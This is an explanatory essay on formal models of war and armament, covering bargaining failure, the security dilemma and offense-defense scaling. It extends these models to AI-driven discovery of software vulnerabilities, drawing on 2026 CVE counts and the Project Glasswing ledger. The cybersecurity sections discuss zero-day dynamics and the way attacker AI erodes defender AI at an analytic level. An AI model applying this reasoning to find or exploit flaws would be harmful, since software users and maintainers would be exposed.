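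Boyce and Bruner's historical example of the effect of numbers is the California gold rush. By the end of 1848, between 5,000 and 10,000 miners had arrived. They set the size of claims at meetings and helped each other drive off claim jumpers. Another 40,000 people came in 1849, and defending a claim became increasingly hard. Boyce and Bruner blame free-riding for the collapse of the system. Crowding probably also played a part. Early arrivals who found the good spots taken could move further along the rivers, but later ones had fewer places to go, so there would have been more disputes even if every miner had kept helping to defend other miners' claims.

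Some groups have avoided the problem by making protection worthwhile for each member. Along the irrigation canals of Valencia in medieval Spain, farmers took water in turn, so each had a reason to watch the one before him and report any waste to a council of farmers. In the Slaughter oil field in Texas, discovered in 1936, more than a hundred landowners failed to agree to run the whole field as one operation. Instead, they reached agreements in smaller groups and formed 28 units. By 1975 they had drilled 427 wells along the boundaries, which pumped water into the ground to keep the oil from moving between units. Boyce and Bruner put the cost of these wells at less than 3 percent of what the field earned.

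## When armed rivals settle and when they go to war

Most armed rivals keep their weapons and divide whatever is in dispute without going to war, knowing roughly what each would get by fighting. War destroys things, so both sides should prefer a division that matches the likely result of a war without the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to find such a division.

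### A deal that both sides prefer to war

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. State 1 has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each state 10. State 1 expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and state 2 expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives state 1 between 50 and 70 is at least as good for both as war. These divisions form the bargaining range, whose width is the sum of the two states' costs, here 20. If state 1 had a 90 percent chance of winning, the range would run from 80 to 100, so it is just as wide for a lopsided pair as for a more even one.

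An expected gain therefore doesn't fully explain why a state fights, since state 1 expects to gain 50 by fighting but could do better by bargaining. Anarchy, the lack of a higher authority to stop a state from fighting, makes war possible but doesn't explain why the two states pass up a deal that would leave both better off.

Arming gets a state a better deal. If state 1 buys weapons that raise its chance of winning to 70 percent, the range of deals both would accept moves up to between 60 and 80, so both states have a reason to keep arming even if they never intend to fight.

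### Why the deal can fail

Fearon's first answer is private information, together with a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose state 1 doesn't know whether state 2 is strong or weak, and both are equally likely. A strong state 2 would win a war 60 percent of the time, which makes war worth 50 to it. A weak one would win 20 percent of the time, which makes war worth 10. State 1 makes one final offer. If it offers 50, state 2 will accept whether strong or weak, and state 1 keeps 50. If it offers 10, only a weak state 2 will accept. State 1 then gets 90 if state 2 is weak and a war worth 30 if it is strong, an average of 60. State 1 therefore makes the low offer, and war breaks out whenever state 2 is strong, which is half of the time.

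State 2 can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak state 2 would announce the same thing to get 50 instead of 10. It would need proof, and some kinds of proof would hurt it. Revealing a secret weapon, for example, gives its rival time to prepare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on advanced AI systems, argues more generally that uncertainty leads to war only if the sides have reasons not to disclose what they know, and that this depends partly on whether they have the technical means to verify it.

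In the example, the same uncertainty leads to war half the time and to a settlement the other half. Erik Gartzke uses this feature of Fearon's theory in *War Is in the Error Term* to argue that its conditions for war are necessary but not sufficient, so explaining why one particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

The second answer is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would suit both sides fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year and next year's income is worth 90 percent as much as this year's, making the territory worth 1,000 in total. A war costs each state 50 and permanently settles who owns the territory. State 1 would win 70 percent of the time this year but, because state 2 is growing, only 30 percent from next year on.

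If state 1 fights now, it can expect 700 − 50 = 650. If it waits, it can get at most the whole 100 this year. Next year state 2 can insist on the 650 that war would then be worth to it, leaving state 1 at most 350, which is worth 315 today. Peace can therefore give state 1 at most 415, so it fights. State 2 expects only 250 from that war and would rather promise state 1 a permanent 70 percent of the territory, but both know that state 2 would demand more once it was stronger. If state 1's chance of winning fell only from 70 to 60 percent, peace could give it up to 685, which is more than it expects from fighting, so the two could settle.

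The third answer is a stake that the rivals can't divide, such as a throne or a holy site. If the 100 must go entirely to one state, giving in is worth 0 and each state prefers to fight. Fearon thought this the weakest of the three answers, because rivals can usually link several issues or pay each other. They could also draw lots, with a 60 percent chance for state 1, and save the cost of the war. But the loser would hold nothing and could still expect 50 (state 1) or 30 (state 2) from fighting, so it might not accept the result. This is again a commitment problem.

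### The war constraint

The bargaining examples take each side's strength as given. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) instead lets two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter an attack or make one possible, and they also improve a state's terms on issues the two settle peacefully. Both states would gain from smaller arsenals, but if arsenals get too small, one of them will gain by attacking. Fearon calls this limit on cooperation the war constraint.

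Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extended the model to cover wars as well as peace in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. Each state has R units of resources a year and spends G on arms. The disputed issues are worth I a year, and in peace the states split them evenly. War eliminates the loser. The winner keeps its own resources, takes all the issues and also gains T a year from the loser's territory. It never needs arms again, but it bears a war cost of C, which the model charges every year for convenience. The discount factor δ is the value of next year's payoff relative to this year's. If the state that attacks first wins with probability p, the two payoffs are

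Peace = (R − G + I/2)/(1 − δ)

War = R − G + p × W/(1 − δ), where W = I − C + δ(R + T)

Peace holds as long as attacking first is no better, which rearranges to

p ≤ (δ(R − G) + I/2)/W

If R = 100, I = 50, C = 50, T = 50 and δ = 0.9, which are the values in one of the paper's proofs multiplied by 100, then W is 135. If both states hold 20 units of arms, peace lasts as long as an attacker's chance of winning is no more than 72 percent. If both hold 50, the limit falls to 52 percent.

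The limit falls because arms make peace less attractive. A state at peace pays for them every year, while the winner of a war can stop paying. Fearon describes a feedback loop in which each state arms to deter the other, which lowers the value of the status quo to both and so makes war more tempting and deterrence harder. In a correction to the article, Fearon notes that a state's arms tend to increase when its rival comes to value territory more.

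War can also be so destructive that no one gains by starting it. With these values, if victory cost the winner more than 70 a year, attacking an unarmed rival would leave the attacker worse off even if success were certain. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and think it may now hold for many countries, because nine states have nuclear weapons and others are under their protection.

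### The security dilemma

A state can also attack because it fears an attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with the influential argument that states compete more fiercely over security when attacking becomes cheaper and more effective. Jervis was writing about the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. For example, a government that buys tanks to defend its border could also use them to invade its neighbor.

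Bressler and colleagues show how this works with a model in which both states choose simultaneously whether to attack. The chance of winning follows the ratio form with m = 1, and the attacker's arms count θ times as much as the defender's. If both attack, each has an even chance of winning. The table uses the values above, with 20 units of arms on each side.

| Attack effectiveness θ | Rival stays home: wait or attack | Rival attacks: wait or attack |
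|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,050 or 530 | 980 or 755 |
| 2 | 1,050 or 980 | 530 or 755 |
| 4 | 1,050 or 1,160 | 350 or 755 |

At θ = 0.5, waiting is better whatever the rival does, so neither state attacks. At θ = 4, attacking is better whatever the rival does, and both end with 755 instead of 1,050. The security dilemma is the middle case, θ = 2. Each state prefers peace if it expects peace, but does better to attack if it expects an attack, because the defender wins only one time in three. A state should attack once it puts the chance of being attacked above about 24 percent, even though neither wants the other's land enough to start a war for it.

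Fearon had thought that whenever there is a peaceful equilibrium, there is also one in which both states attack. Bressler and colleagues find that this second equilibrium exists only if θ is above 1, because otherwise a state that expects an attack would rather defend.

A fourth case arises when defense has the advantage but peace has become very expensive. If θ is 0.9 and each state holds 60 units of arms, peace is worth 650, attacking about 680 and being attacked about 750, so each state hopes the other will strike first. Bressler and colleagues call this case "rope-a-dope", after Muhammad Ali's tactic of leaning on the ropes while George Foreman tired himself out. They see similar reasoning in the German plan for Verdun in 1916. Erich von Falkenhayn wanted to threaten the city so that the French would counterattack into his artillery, and he expected to lose two men for every five the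 French lost. Instead, both armies lost similar numbers, more than 700,000 men in total.

### How much it takes to deter

The arsenals in the examples so far were fixed. When states choose their arms, an attacker can build up before it strikes, which makes deterrence much harder. At θ = 0.7, a state with 20 units of arms would win only 41 percent of the time if it attacked a rival with the same number. If it first put all 100 of its units into arms, it would win 78 percent of the time. Attacking would then be worth 1,050, exactly as much as peace, so 20 units is the smallest arsenal that keeps both states safe.

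At θ = 0.8, no arsenal is large enough to make peace worth more than an all-out attack. With 20 units on each side, an attack is worth 1,080 and peace 1,050. With 25 units the figures are 1,029 and 1,000, and with 30 they are 982 and 950. Larger arsenals make an attack less valuable, but they lower the value of peace by about as much. With these values, peace holds only up to a θ of about 0.72, so it fails even at some levels where defense still has an advantage.

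The next table gives the equilibrium at several values of θ. The last column shows the total value to each state as a yearly income. Two states that never armed would each have 125.

| θ | Outcome | Arms, each state | Yearly value, each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Peace | 2 | 123 |
| 0.5 | Peace | 7 | 118 |
| 0.7 | Peace | 20 | 105 |
| 1 | War | 100 | 68 |
| 20 | War | 61 | 71 |
| 100 | War | 13 | 76 |

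The peaceful rows also depend on the assumption, which Bressler and colleagues share with Fearon, that a state won't cut its arsenal below the level that deters attack because it would then do too badly in bargaining over the disputed issues. Without that assumption, a state might save money by cutting its arms while its rival wasn't prepared to attack. The states would then choose their arms levels unpredictably, and war would sometimes follow.

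### Why welfare is U-shaped

The value to each state falls as θ rises from 0.2 to about 1, then recovers. Bressler and colleagues give three reasons for this U shape. The first is that, in peace, each state needs a larger arsenal to deter the other when attacks are more effective.

The second mechanism concerns how much states spend on arms once they expect war. Between equal armies, the gain from a slightly larger army is proportional to θ/(1 + θ)², which is 0.25 at θ = 1, 0.16 at θ = 4 and 0.01 at θ = 100. When attack has an overwhelming advantage, the result depends on who attacks, and a bigger army adds little. States therefore spend less on arms and consume more. This mechanism disappears if states are extremely patient, because they then value the prize so highly that they put everything into arms at any θ.

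The third reason is that wars get shorter as θ rises. In the last version of the model, a war is a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(1 + θ). A war averages 11 operations at θ = 0.1, two at θ = 1 and 1.1 at θ = 10. If each operation costs the winner 25 a year, war is worth 68 a year to each state at θ = 1, as in the table, and 77 at θ = 4.

Bressler and colleagues conclude that a strong advantage for defense is best, a strong advantage for attack is second best, and the middle is worst, because deterrence there requires heavy arms and wars are long and large. The example supports only part of this ranking. The bottom of the U is in the middle, but war is worth only 76 even at θ = 100, while the most expensive peace these states can sustain is worth about 98.

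The paper also argues that a big jump in attack effectiveness can leave states better off than a costly peace, by bringing on a decisive war after which nobody needs arms. With fixed war costs, this requires the arsenal each state needs for deterrence to exceed half of C + δ(R − T). That is 47.5 units at the paper's own values, where deterrence never takes more than 27. The argument works when war costs are low and the winner values the conquered land nearly as much as the loser did. Even then, the total averages the payoffs of the winner and a state that no longer exists, so people in the losing state may be worse off.

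### The historical cases

Japan's Warring States period, from 1467 to 1600, is the paper's main example of the long, costly middle. Hundreds of warlords held castles that their rivals could rarely take, and their armies were loose alliances of small bands who fought for promised rewards. In the late sixteenth century three warlords built large permanent armies, and one of them, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, used siege cannon to take castles quickly. Japan was united by 1600 and then stayed at peace for more than two centuries. China's period of war began in 475 BC. Better siege engines and standing armies came toward its end, and the state of Qin conquered its rivals in nine years.

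These cases fit the model, but it is hard to tell whether attack had become more effective in general or the winners were just better organized than everyone else. Conquest also did not bring lasting peace at once in China, where the Qin dynasty collapsed in rebellion about fifteen years later.

In his campaigns against Austria, Prussia and Russia, Napoleon used the largest army where attack was least effective, as the second mechanism implies. In central Europe, where his troops could live off rich farmland and the capitals were close, he attacked at once with the men he had. He invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and took Vienna in about two months, and he invaded Prussia in 1806 with 160,000 and was in Berlin after 19 days. Russia was poorer and much larger, so he spent half a year assembling 685,000 men to invade it. Most of them died, deserted or were captured.

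In two other cases, the expense of keeping large armies in peacetime may have contributed to war. German military spending rose from 1 percent of national product in 1933 to 20 percent in 1938, and the historian Adam Tooze argues that the buildup made peace increasingly untenable. After unifying Japan, Hideyoshi had a huge idle army, which he sent to Korea in 1592. But he had also promised his followers new lands, and Hitler wanted a war of conquest anyway, so it's hard to say how much the cost of the armies contributed.

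Bressler and colleagues urge caution about their result. Leaders have often overestimated how well an attack would work, and many of the worst wars began as attempts at a quick victory, including Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. If a government believes that θ is 20 when it is 1, it may choose war and end up at the bottom of the U. The researchers also note that voluntary federation would end the arms burden without a war, and that a bad regime is harder to remove once it rules everyone. They acknowledge that their model leaves out nuclear accidents and harm to third countries.

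### From two states to many

The recovery on the right side of the U depends on there being only two states, because the winner then has nobody left to fear and stops arming. Going from anarchy to a single ruler among a hundred equal states takes 99 eliminations, and each state has a 1 percent chance of surviving.

A third state can make peace between the other two easier to keep. At θ = 0.8, two states alone can't deter each other. In an extension that is not in the paper, the winner would still need 20 units of arms a year to hold off a third state, which lowers W from 135 to 117. An all-out attack on a rival with 20 units of arms is then worth 936, less than the 1,050 that peace is worth, so neither attacks.

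Having more states can also make peace harder to keep. Two attackers who combined their arms against a state with 20 units would win 88 percent of the time at θ = 0.7, compared with 78 percent for one attacker, although they would have to share the land. A state at war may also leave itself open to its other neighbors, which could discourage it from attacking or invite another state to join in. The model has no alliances, so the U shape is a result about pairs of states and would be risky to apply to a world of many.

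### Why a longer horizon can favor war

People who expect to deal with each other for a long time usually have more reason to cooperate, because if they cheat today, they lose cooperation tomorrow. In Muthoo's model of property rights, for example, two players who value the future enough can leave each other's output alone. But in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) find that war becomes more likely as the future becomes more important, because a winner today may have a permanent advantage afterward.

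In an example simpler than their model, two equal states contest their pooled output every year at m = 1. In armed peace, each puts 50 of its 100 units into arms and ends each year with 50. War would leave both with no output that year and permanently destroy 30 percent of their combined resources. The winner would then have the remaining 140 units each year and no rival to arm against. Since each state has an even chance of winning, it can expect nothing from war this year and 70 in each later year.

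If next year counts half as much as this year, armed peace is worth 100 in total and war is worth 70. If next year counts 90 percent as much, armed peace is worth 500 and war is worth 630. Both states prefer war when next year counts more than about 71 percent as much as this year, even though each knows exactly how strong the other is.

Patient states would do better still by disarming for good, which would be worth 1,000 to each at 90 percent. But a state that secretly armed against a disarmed rival would be sure to win, and the 140 units it would own from next year on are worth 1,260. This is again a commitment problem. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, assume that adversaries can't enforce long-term contracts in arms and find conditions under which even short-term settlements fail. Skaperdas (2008), in *An economic approach to analyzing civil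 wars*, writes that the obstacles to such contracts include geography, ethnic and social distance, and outside powers who intervene for geopolitical reasons or profit. McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested the effect of the horizon in the laboratory and report in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* that it agreed with the theory.

Patience also makes peace harder to sustain in the model with the war constraint. At θ = 0.7, 20 units of arms are just enough to deter an attack when δ = 0.9, but no arsenal is large enough when δ = 0.95.

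The two views of patience make different assumptions about the loser, which survives and can punish the winner in Muthoo's model but is eliminated here. Whether patience can make fighting worthwhile also depends on how much the war destroys. If the war in the example permanently destroyed half of all resources instead of 30 percent, the winner would own only 100 units, and no amount of patience would make fighting worthwhile.

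## How growing capability shifts the balance between attack and defense

In the models so far, attack effectiveness (θ) stays fixed. If a unit of attack counts for half a unit of defense when each side spends ten units, it still does when each spends ten million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) drop that assumption in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* and ask what happens when both sides spend more and nothing else changes. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not the Michelle Garfinkel who wrote with Skaperdas and Syropoulos.) In their two main cases, growth in spending helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In the earlier fortification model, θ could therefore be above 1 for a middle stretch of that growth, during which a defender does better to tolerate some raids than to stop them all.

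### Two measures of the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe model the expected success of an attack as a function of how much the attacker and the defender spend. One of their measures, success-from-a-ratio, is the expected success of an attack as both sides' spending grows at a fixed ratio. The other, ratio-for-success, is the defender's spending divided by the least the attacker could spend to reach a given level of success. On both measures, a higher number means an easier attack.

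Military writers often give the balance as a single ratio, such as three dollars of attack to overcome each dollar of defense. A single ratio makes sense only if six dollars of attack would also overcome two of defense. The ratio form has this property built in, so models that use it can't show the balance shifting when both sides increase their spending in the same proportion.

### Gaps in a thin line

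Suppose a defender guards ten points along a border and doesn't know where the attack will come. It spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker masses its own at a few points. At most one unit of force can usefully fight at any point, since more would get in each other's way. Each defending unit destroys two attacking units. The force that gets through at a fully attacked point is then

1 − 2 × D/10

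With one unit on each side, the defender has 0.1 units at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. The table repeats this calculation for larger numbers of units. Its last two columns show what the attacker needs to get one full unit through.

| Force on each side | Force that gets through | Attacking force needed to get one unit through | Ratio-for-success |
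|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | no force is enough | 0 |

At five units, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is just enough to stop the largest force the attacker can put there. Without its local advantage, the defender could still lose a point held by half a unit to an attacker at full concentration.

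Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with two cases from the Second World War. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany went through the gap. In Normandy, the Allies hid their landing points, so the German army had to spread out along the coast. If both sides had had much larger forces, Germany could have held every plausible beach. If both had had much smaller ones, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything. These two alternative outcomes are guesses, but they show how the size of both forces can affect whether an attack succeeds.

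The model assumes that no reinforcements arrive and that all points are alike. A defender who could move troops quickly to the point of attack would do better at low force levels. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that relaxing such assumptions does not change the basic pattern. A much more detailed military model from 1991, with several dozen parameters, shows the same pattern.

### Searching for the same flaws

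A zero day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix it don't. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a system contains a finite stock of N flaws and that programmers add no new ones during the search. One unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left, and neither side's discoveries depend on the other's. The defender repairs whatever it finds at once. The attacker then ends up with

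zero days = A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them equally hard. When each has found 10, about 9 of the attacker's 10 are zero days, meaning flaws the defender has missed. The number of zero days peaks at about 25, when each side has found 50, and then falls, reaching zero when the defender has found all 100.

The early part of this curve fits security researcher Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that defenders gain little by looking for flaws, because an attacker would rarely have found the same ones. This is nearly true when each side finds 1% of the flaws, but quite wrong when each finds 90%.

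The assumption that matters most is that defenders promptly repair the vulnerabilities they find. If we extend the published model so that they repair only a share r of them, the number of zero days becomes A × (1 − rD/N).

| Flaws each side has found, out of 100 | Zero days if defenders repair all they find | If they repair 90% | If they repair half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 19 | 19 | 22 |
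| 50 | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 75 | 19 | 24 | 47 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

If defenders repair half or less of what they find, more search by both sides keeps helping the attacker and never starts to favor defense, however good the search tools become.

An attacker may also need only one flaw. If each side has a 99 percent chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker still has at least one zero day, a flaw the defender missed, 63 percent of the time. Defenders who care about the worst case therefore have to find nearly every flaw before growing capability makes them safe.

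More attackers make the early phase worse. Suppose ten attackers search independently, each as hard as the defender. When the defender and each attacker have found 10 of the 100 flaws, about 59 are unrepaired and known to at least one attacker, compared with 9 when there is a single attacker. The peak is about 71 and comes sooner, when each has found about a fifth of the flaws. But the number still falls to zero once the defender has found everything, because one repair works against all ten attackers, as a single wall does against many raiders.

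The assumption that no new flaws appear matters less than it seems, as long as defenders fix flaws as fast as they find them. Suppose programmers add 20 flaws a year, and each year both sides find the same share of the flaws they don't yet know. The attacker ends up with a steady stock of about 95 zero days if that share is 10 percent, 13 if it is 50 percent, and 2 if it is 90 percent. In this long-run version, better search always helps the defender. The phase that favors attack comes from starting with an old stock of flaws that nobody has searched for yet.

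### When the easy flaws go first

Two sides with similar tools will often find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favors the defender, who repairs more of the flaws the attacker would have used. In the extreme case, both sides find the flaws in the same order, easiest first, and the attacker gains only by searching deeper than the defender. How deep it is worth searching depends on how quickly the returns to search fall.

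Suppose again that there are 100 flaws, each worth as much to either side as an hour of search. Each side would like to stop where another hour finds only one more flaw. But if both stopped there, the attacker would find nothing new and would do better not to search. If the attacker doesn't search, the defender has no reason to either, and then the attacker would want to start. So in equilibrium, at least one side must choose at random. The defender searches just deep enough that searching deeper would barely be worth the attacker's time, and the attacker sometimes searches deeper and sometimes doesn't search at all. Ewerhart's model of insurgency has a similar structure.

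The table compares two patterns of returns. In the short-tail case, each hour of searching finds the same share of the remaining flaws. In the long-tail case, the search starts at the same rate but slows much more, because many of the flaws are rare and hard to find. If both searches start at ten flaws an hour, finding 90 flaws takes 23 hours with a short tail and 90 hours with a long one.

| Flaws per hour at the start | Attacker's average zero days, short tail | Attacker's average zero days, long tail |
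|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Better tools still help the attacker first and the defender later when each side chooses how hard to search. With a long tail, the attacker's advantage fades much more slowly. It is unclear which pattern real software follows, and this may change with each generation of tools.

### When the attacker's AI wears down the defender's

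A defender's tools can also lose value because the attacker adapts to them. If a company gets good at spotting one kind of intrusion, attackers put their effort into avoiding detection. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models this as a contest in which the attacker chooses an amount of AI, a, and the defender an amount d. The odds of a break-in are

odds = starting odds × h/(1 + e × d)

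Here h is the potency of the attack, which rises with a, and e is the effectiveness of each unit of the defender's AI, which falls as a rises. Bono calls the fall in e the adversarial discount. The attacker's AI therefore both strengthens the attack and weakens the defender's AI, but the second effect helps the attacker only if the defender has some AI.

Suppose that h = √(1 + a), e = 1/(1 + a), and the chance of a break-in is 20 percent when nobody uses AI. If the defender alone has 3 units of AI, the chance falls to 6 percent. If the attacker also has 3 units, it rises to 22 percent. It would be only 11 percent if the attacker's AI made attacks more potent without eroding the defense.

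Bono's arms race ratio, R, is the effect of one more unit of the attacker's AI divided by the effect of one more unit of the defender's. A value below 1 favors the defender. In Bono's example, R rises from 0.5 before either side invests to 1.6 when each has 3 units. A defender can thus lose an initial advantage as the race goes on, partly because its own investment gives the attacker more to erode.

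According to Bono, there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest if each unit of the attacker's AI adds less potency than the one before and e falls no faster than 1/(1 + βa), where β is the speed of erosion. If e falls faster, for example exponentially, there may be several equilibria. When there is only one, the two sides reach it from any starting point as long as they adjust gradually. A defender that invests late suffers more break-ins along the way but reaches the same equilibrium.

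The proof of uniqueness has a gap. It substitutes the defender's best reply into the attacker's payoff and then maximizes that payoff, which describes an attacker that moves first and foresees the reply. In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker takes the defender's investment as given. The next table gives the Nash equilibria for the same example when a break-in is worth 100 to the attacker and costs the defender 100, and each unit of AI costs 1. Each row has only one equilibrium, but Bono's condition doesn't guarantee that in general.

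| Speed of erosion, β | Attacker's AI | Defender's AI | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 18.5 | 13 | 23% |
| 1 | 17.5 | 6 | 45% |

Without erosion, the arms race cuts break-ins to about a third of the starting level. At β = 0.2, both sides spend far more, and break-ins end up roughly at the starting level. At β = 1, break-ins more than double, and the defender spends less because its AI no longer helps much. The defender therefore gains in this model when erosion is slow, but nobody seems to have measured β.

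Bono's main result concerns defenders that must watch many entry points. If they divide their attention evenly and clues from one point reveal nothing about the others, R at the start of the race grows in proportion to the number of points. In the example, it rises from 0.5 for one point to 5 for ten and 50 for a hundred. If every clue is equally useful everywhere, R stays at 0.5. If clues are half as useful at other points as where they were found, R is 0.9 for ten points and just below 1 for a hundred.

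The result for full sharing nearly follows from the assumption that every point gets the whole budget of attention, so the finding for partial sharing is more useful. Clues from other organizations would help too, but they are a public good, like shared security in Boyce and Bruner's model. Bono argues, without a formal model of many defenders, that companies will share too little and spend too much on private defenses that mainly send attackers to somebody else.

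### What the 2026 figures show

Placing real software on these curves requires knowing how many flaws remain, how many each side has found and how many the defenders repair. Public figures cover only part of this, because catalogs mostly record flaws found by defenders and independent researchers, and attackers don't publish theirs.

The search for software flaws has clearly grown. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that entries in the main public catalog of software flaws, known as CVEs, passed 100,000 for the year by mid-November. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) puts the count above 70,000 by the end of September, up 105 percent on a year earlier. Microsoft used to announce about 100 flaws a month. It announced 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), an analysis from Cisco's security research unit, Talos.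 The analysis attributes the surge to AI models working through old code.

Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*, counts 1,235 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's November Patch Tuesday, while Otto (2026), in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, counts roughly 1,090. Both figures are lower than October's 1,415, but a one-month drop is weak evidence that the stock of vulnerabilities is running out.

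Attackers' use of software flaws has grown much less than the number of flaws reported. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and Rosendahl finds that additions to it rose 37 percent. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that attackers had used three of Microsoft's 975 September flaws and one of its 1,415 October flaws. *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), a count of Microsoft's data by the small firm KBY Technologies, lists 5,552 flaws for the year to the end of November, 4.7 times the 2025 figure. The number that attackers used fell from 23 to 21.

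Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) gives less reassuring figures, which Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. Attackers used an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up about 70 percent from 10.5 a month in 2025. Zero days among them rose from 8 to 11 a month.

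The falling share of exploited flaws is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If defenders report twice as many flaws, the share falls even when attackers do as much damage as before. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI has so far helped research more than exploitation. That may be right, but defenders also had a chance to fix the flaws that their AI found and reported. The number of exploited flaws is a better guide, and by most of these counts it is rising, though much more slowly than the number discovered. Because detecting exploitation takes time, later reports may raise the 2026 numbers.

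### Finding is outrunning fixing

The gap between finding and fixing software flaws is easiest to see in the records of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected partners an AI model to search important software. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its own search has found in open-source software, which is free for anyone to use and often maintained by volunteers. The security firm VulnCheck has followed the ledger. The table combines figures from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

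| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In two months the search added almost 12,000 findings, and maintainers fixed 15. Taken at face value, about 4 percent of the reported flaws have a fix. In the example above, that share would need to reach half for more search to eventually help defenders.

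The ledger's figure is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. Many reports are also recent, and some are wrong or duplicates. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Part of the delay comes before maintainers hear of a flaw. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had been able to review about 6,000.

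Microsoft's monthly totals count flaws it has fixed, so a large company with paid engineers seems much closer to the case of full repair. The same growth in AI search for flaws may therefore help defenders of commercial software while helping attackers of volunteer projects. But commercial products contain a lot of open-source code, so weaknesses in volunteer projects will soon affect commercial software too.

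Dontje expects the numbers to level off and fall once AI has cleared the backlog of vulnerabilities in old code and developers check new code before release. This matches the vulnerability model, in which the stock of vulnerabilities is finite. A finite stock seems plausible for old code, but it may keep refilling if AI also lets people write far more software.

### Who gets to search first

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides start at the same time. In practice, companies keep the strongest AI models closed and decide who may use them, while the best open models, which anyone can download, trail by some months. Attackers who can't get access to a closed model, or can't get around its safeguards, have to wait until an open model catches up. Anthropic deliberately used this delay to help defenders. According to Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, about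 50 partners had its Claude Mythos Preview model from early April, so they could search their own software for vulnerabilities before most attackers had anything comparable.

The finite-stock model illustrates how much a head start matters. Suppose there are 100 flaws, each side finds ten a month once it has a good enough model, and defenders repair each flaw as soon as they find it. If both sides start together, the attacker's zero days peak at 25. The peak falls to 4 if the defender starts six months earlier and rises to 64 if the attacker does.

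Slow repair uses up most of the advantage of a head start. If defenders can fix only five flaws a month, a six-month head start still leaves a peak of almost 25, the same as no head start with prompt repair. Todd (2026) reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts regard fixing flaws as the bottleneck. A published fix can help attackers for a while, because AI lets them work out the flaw from the fix faster, and users who haven't installed the fix remain exposed. Rosendahl finds that a third of the flaws CISA added to its list in 2026 date from 2025 or earlier.

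A shorter lag between closed and open models gives defenders less time to fix flaws, and each stronger model may expose flaws that earlier ones missed, so defenders have to start fixing again. The lag also helps only those with access to the closed models. A small software project without access may have nothing better than the open models its attackers use. The owners of closed models, or governments that can use them, could search for flaws to exploit as easily as for flaws to fix.

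### Why missiles, drones and diseases may differ

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough for growth to favor attack first and defense later:

- the defender holds any point that it covers fully
- with enough spending, the defender can cover every point
- at lower spending, some points have gaps that the attacker can use
- the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and gets somewhere if it succeeds at one

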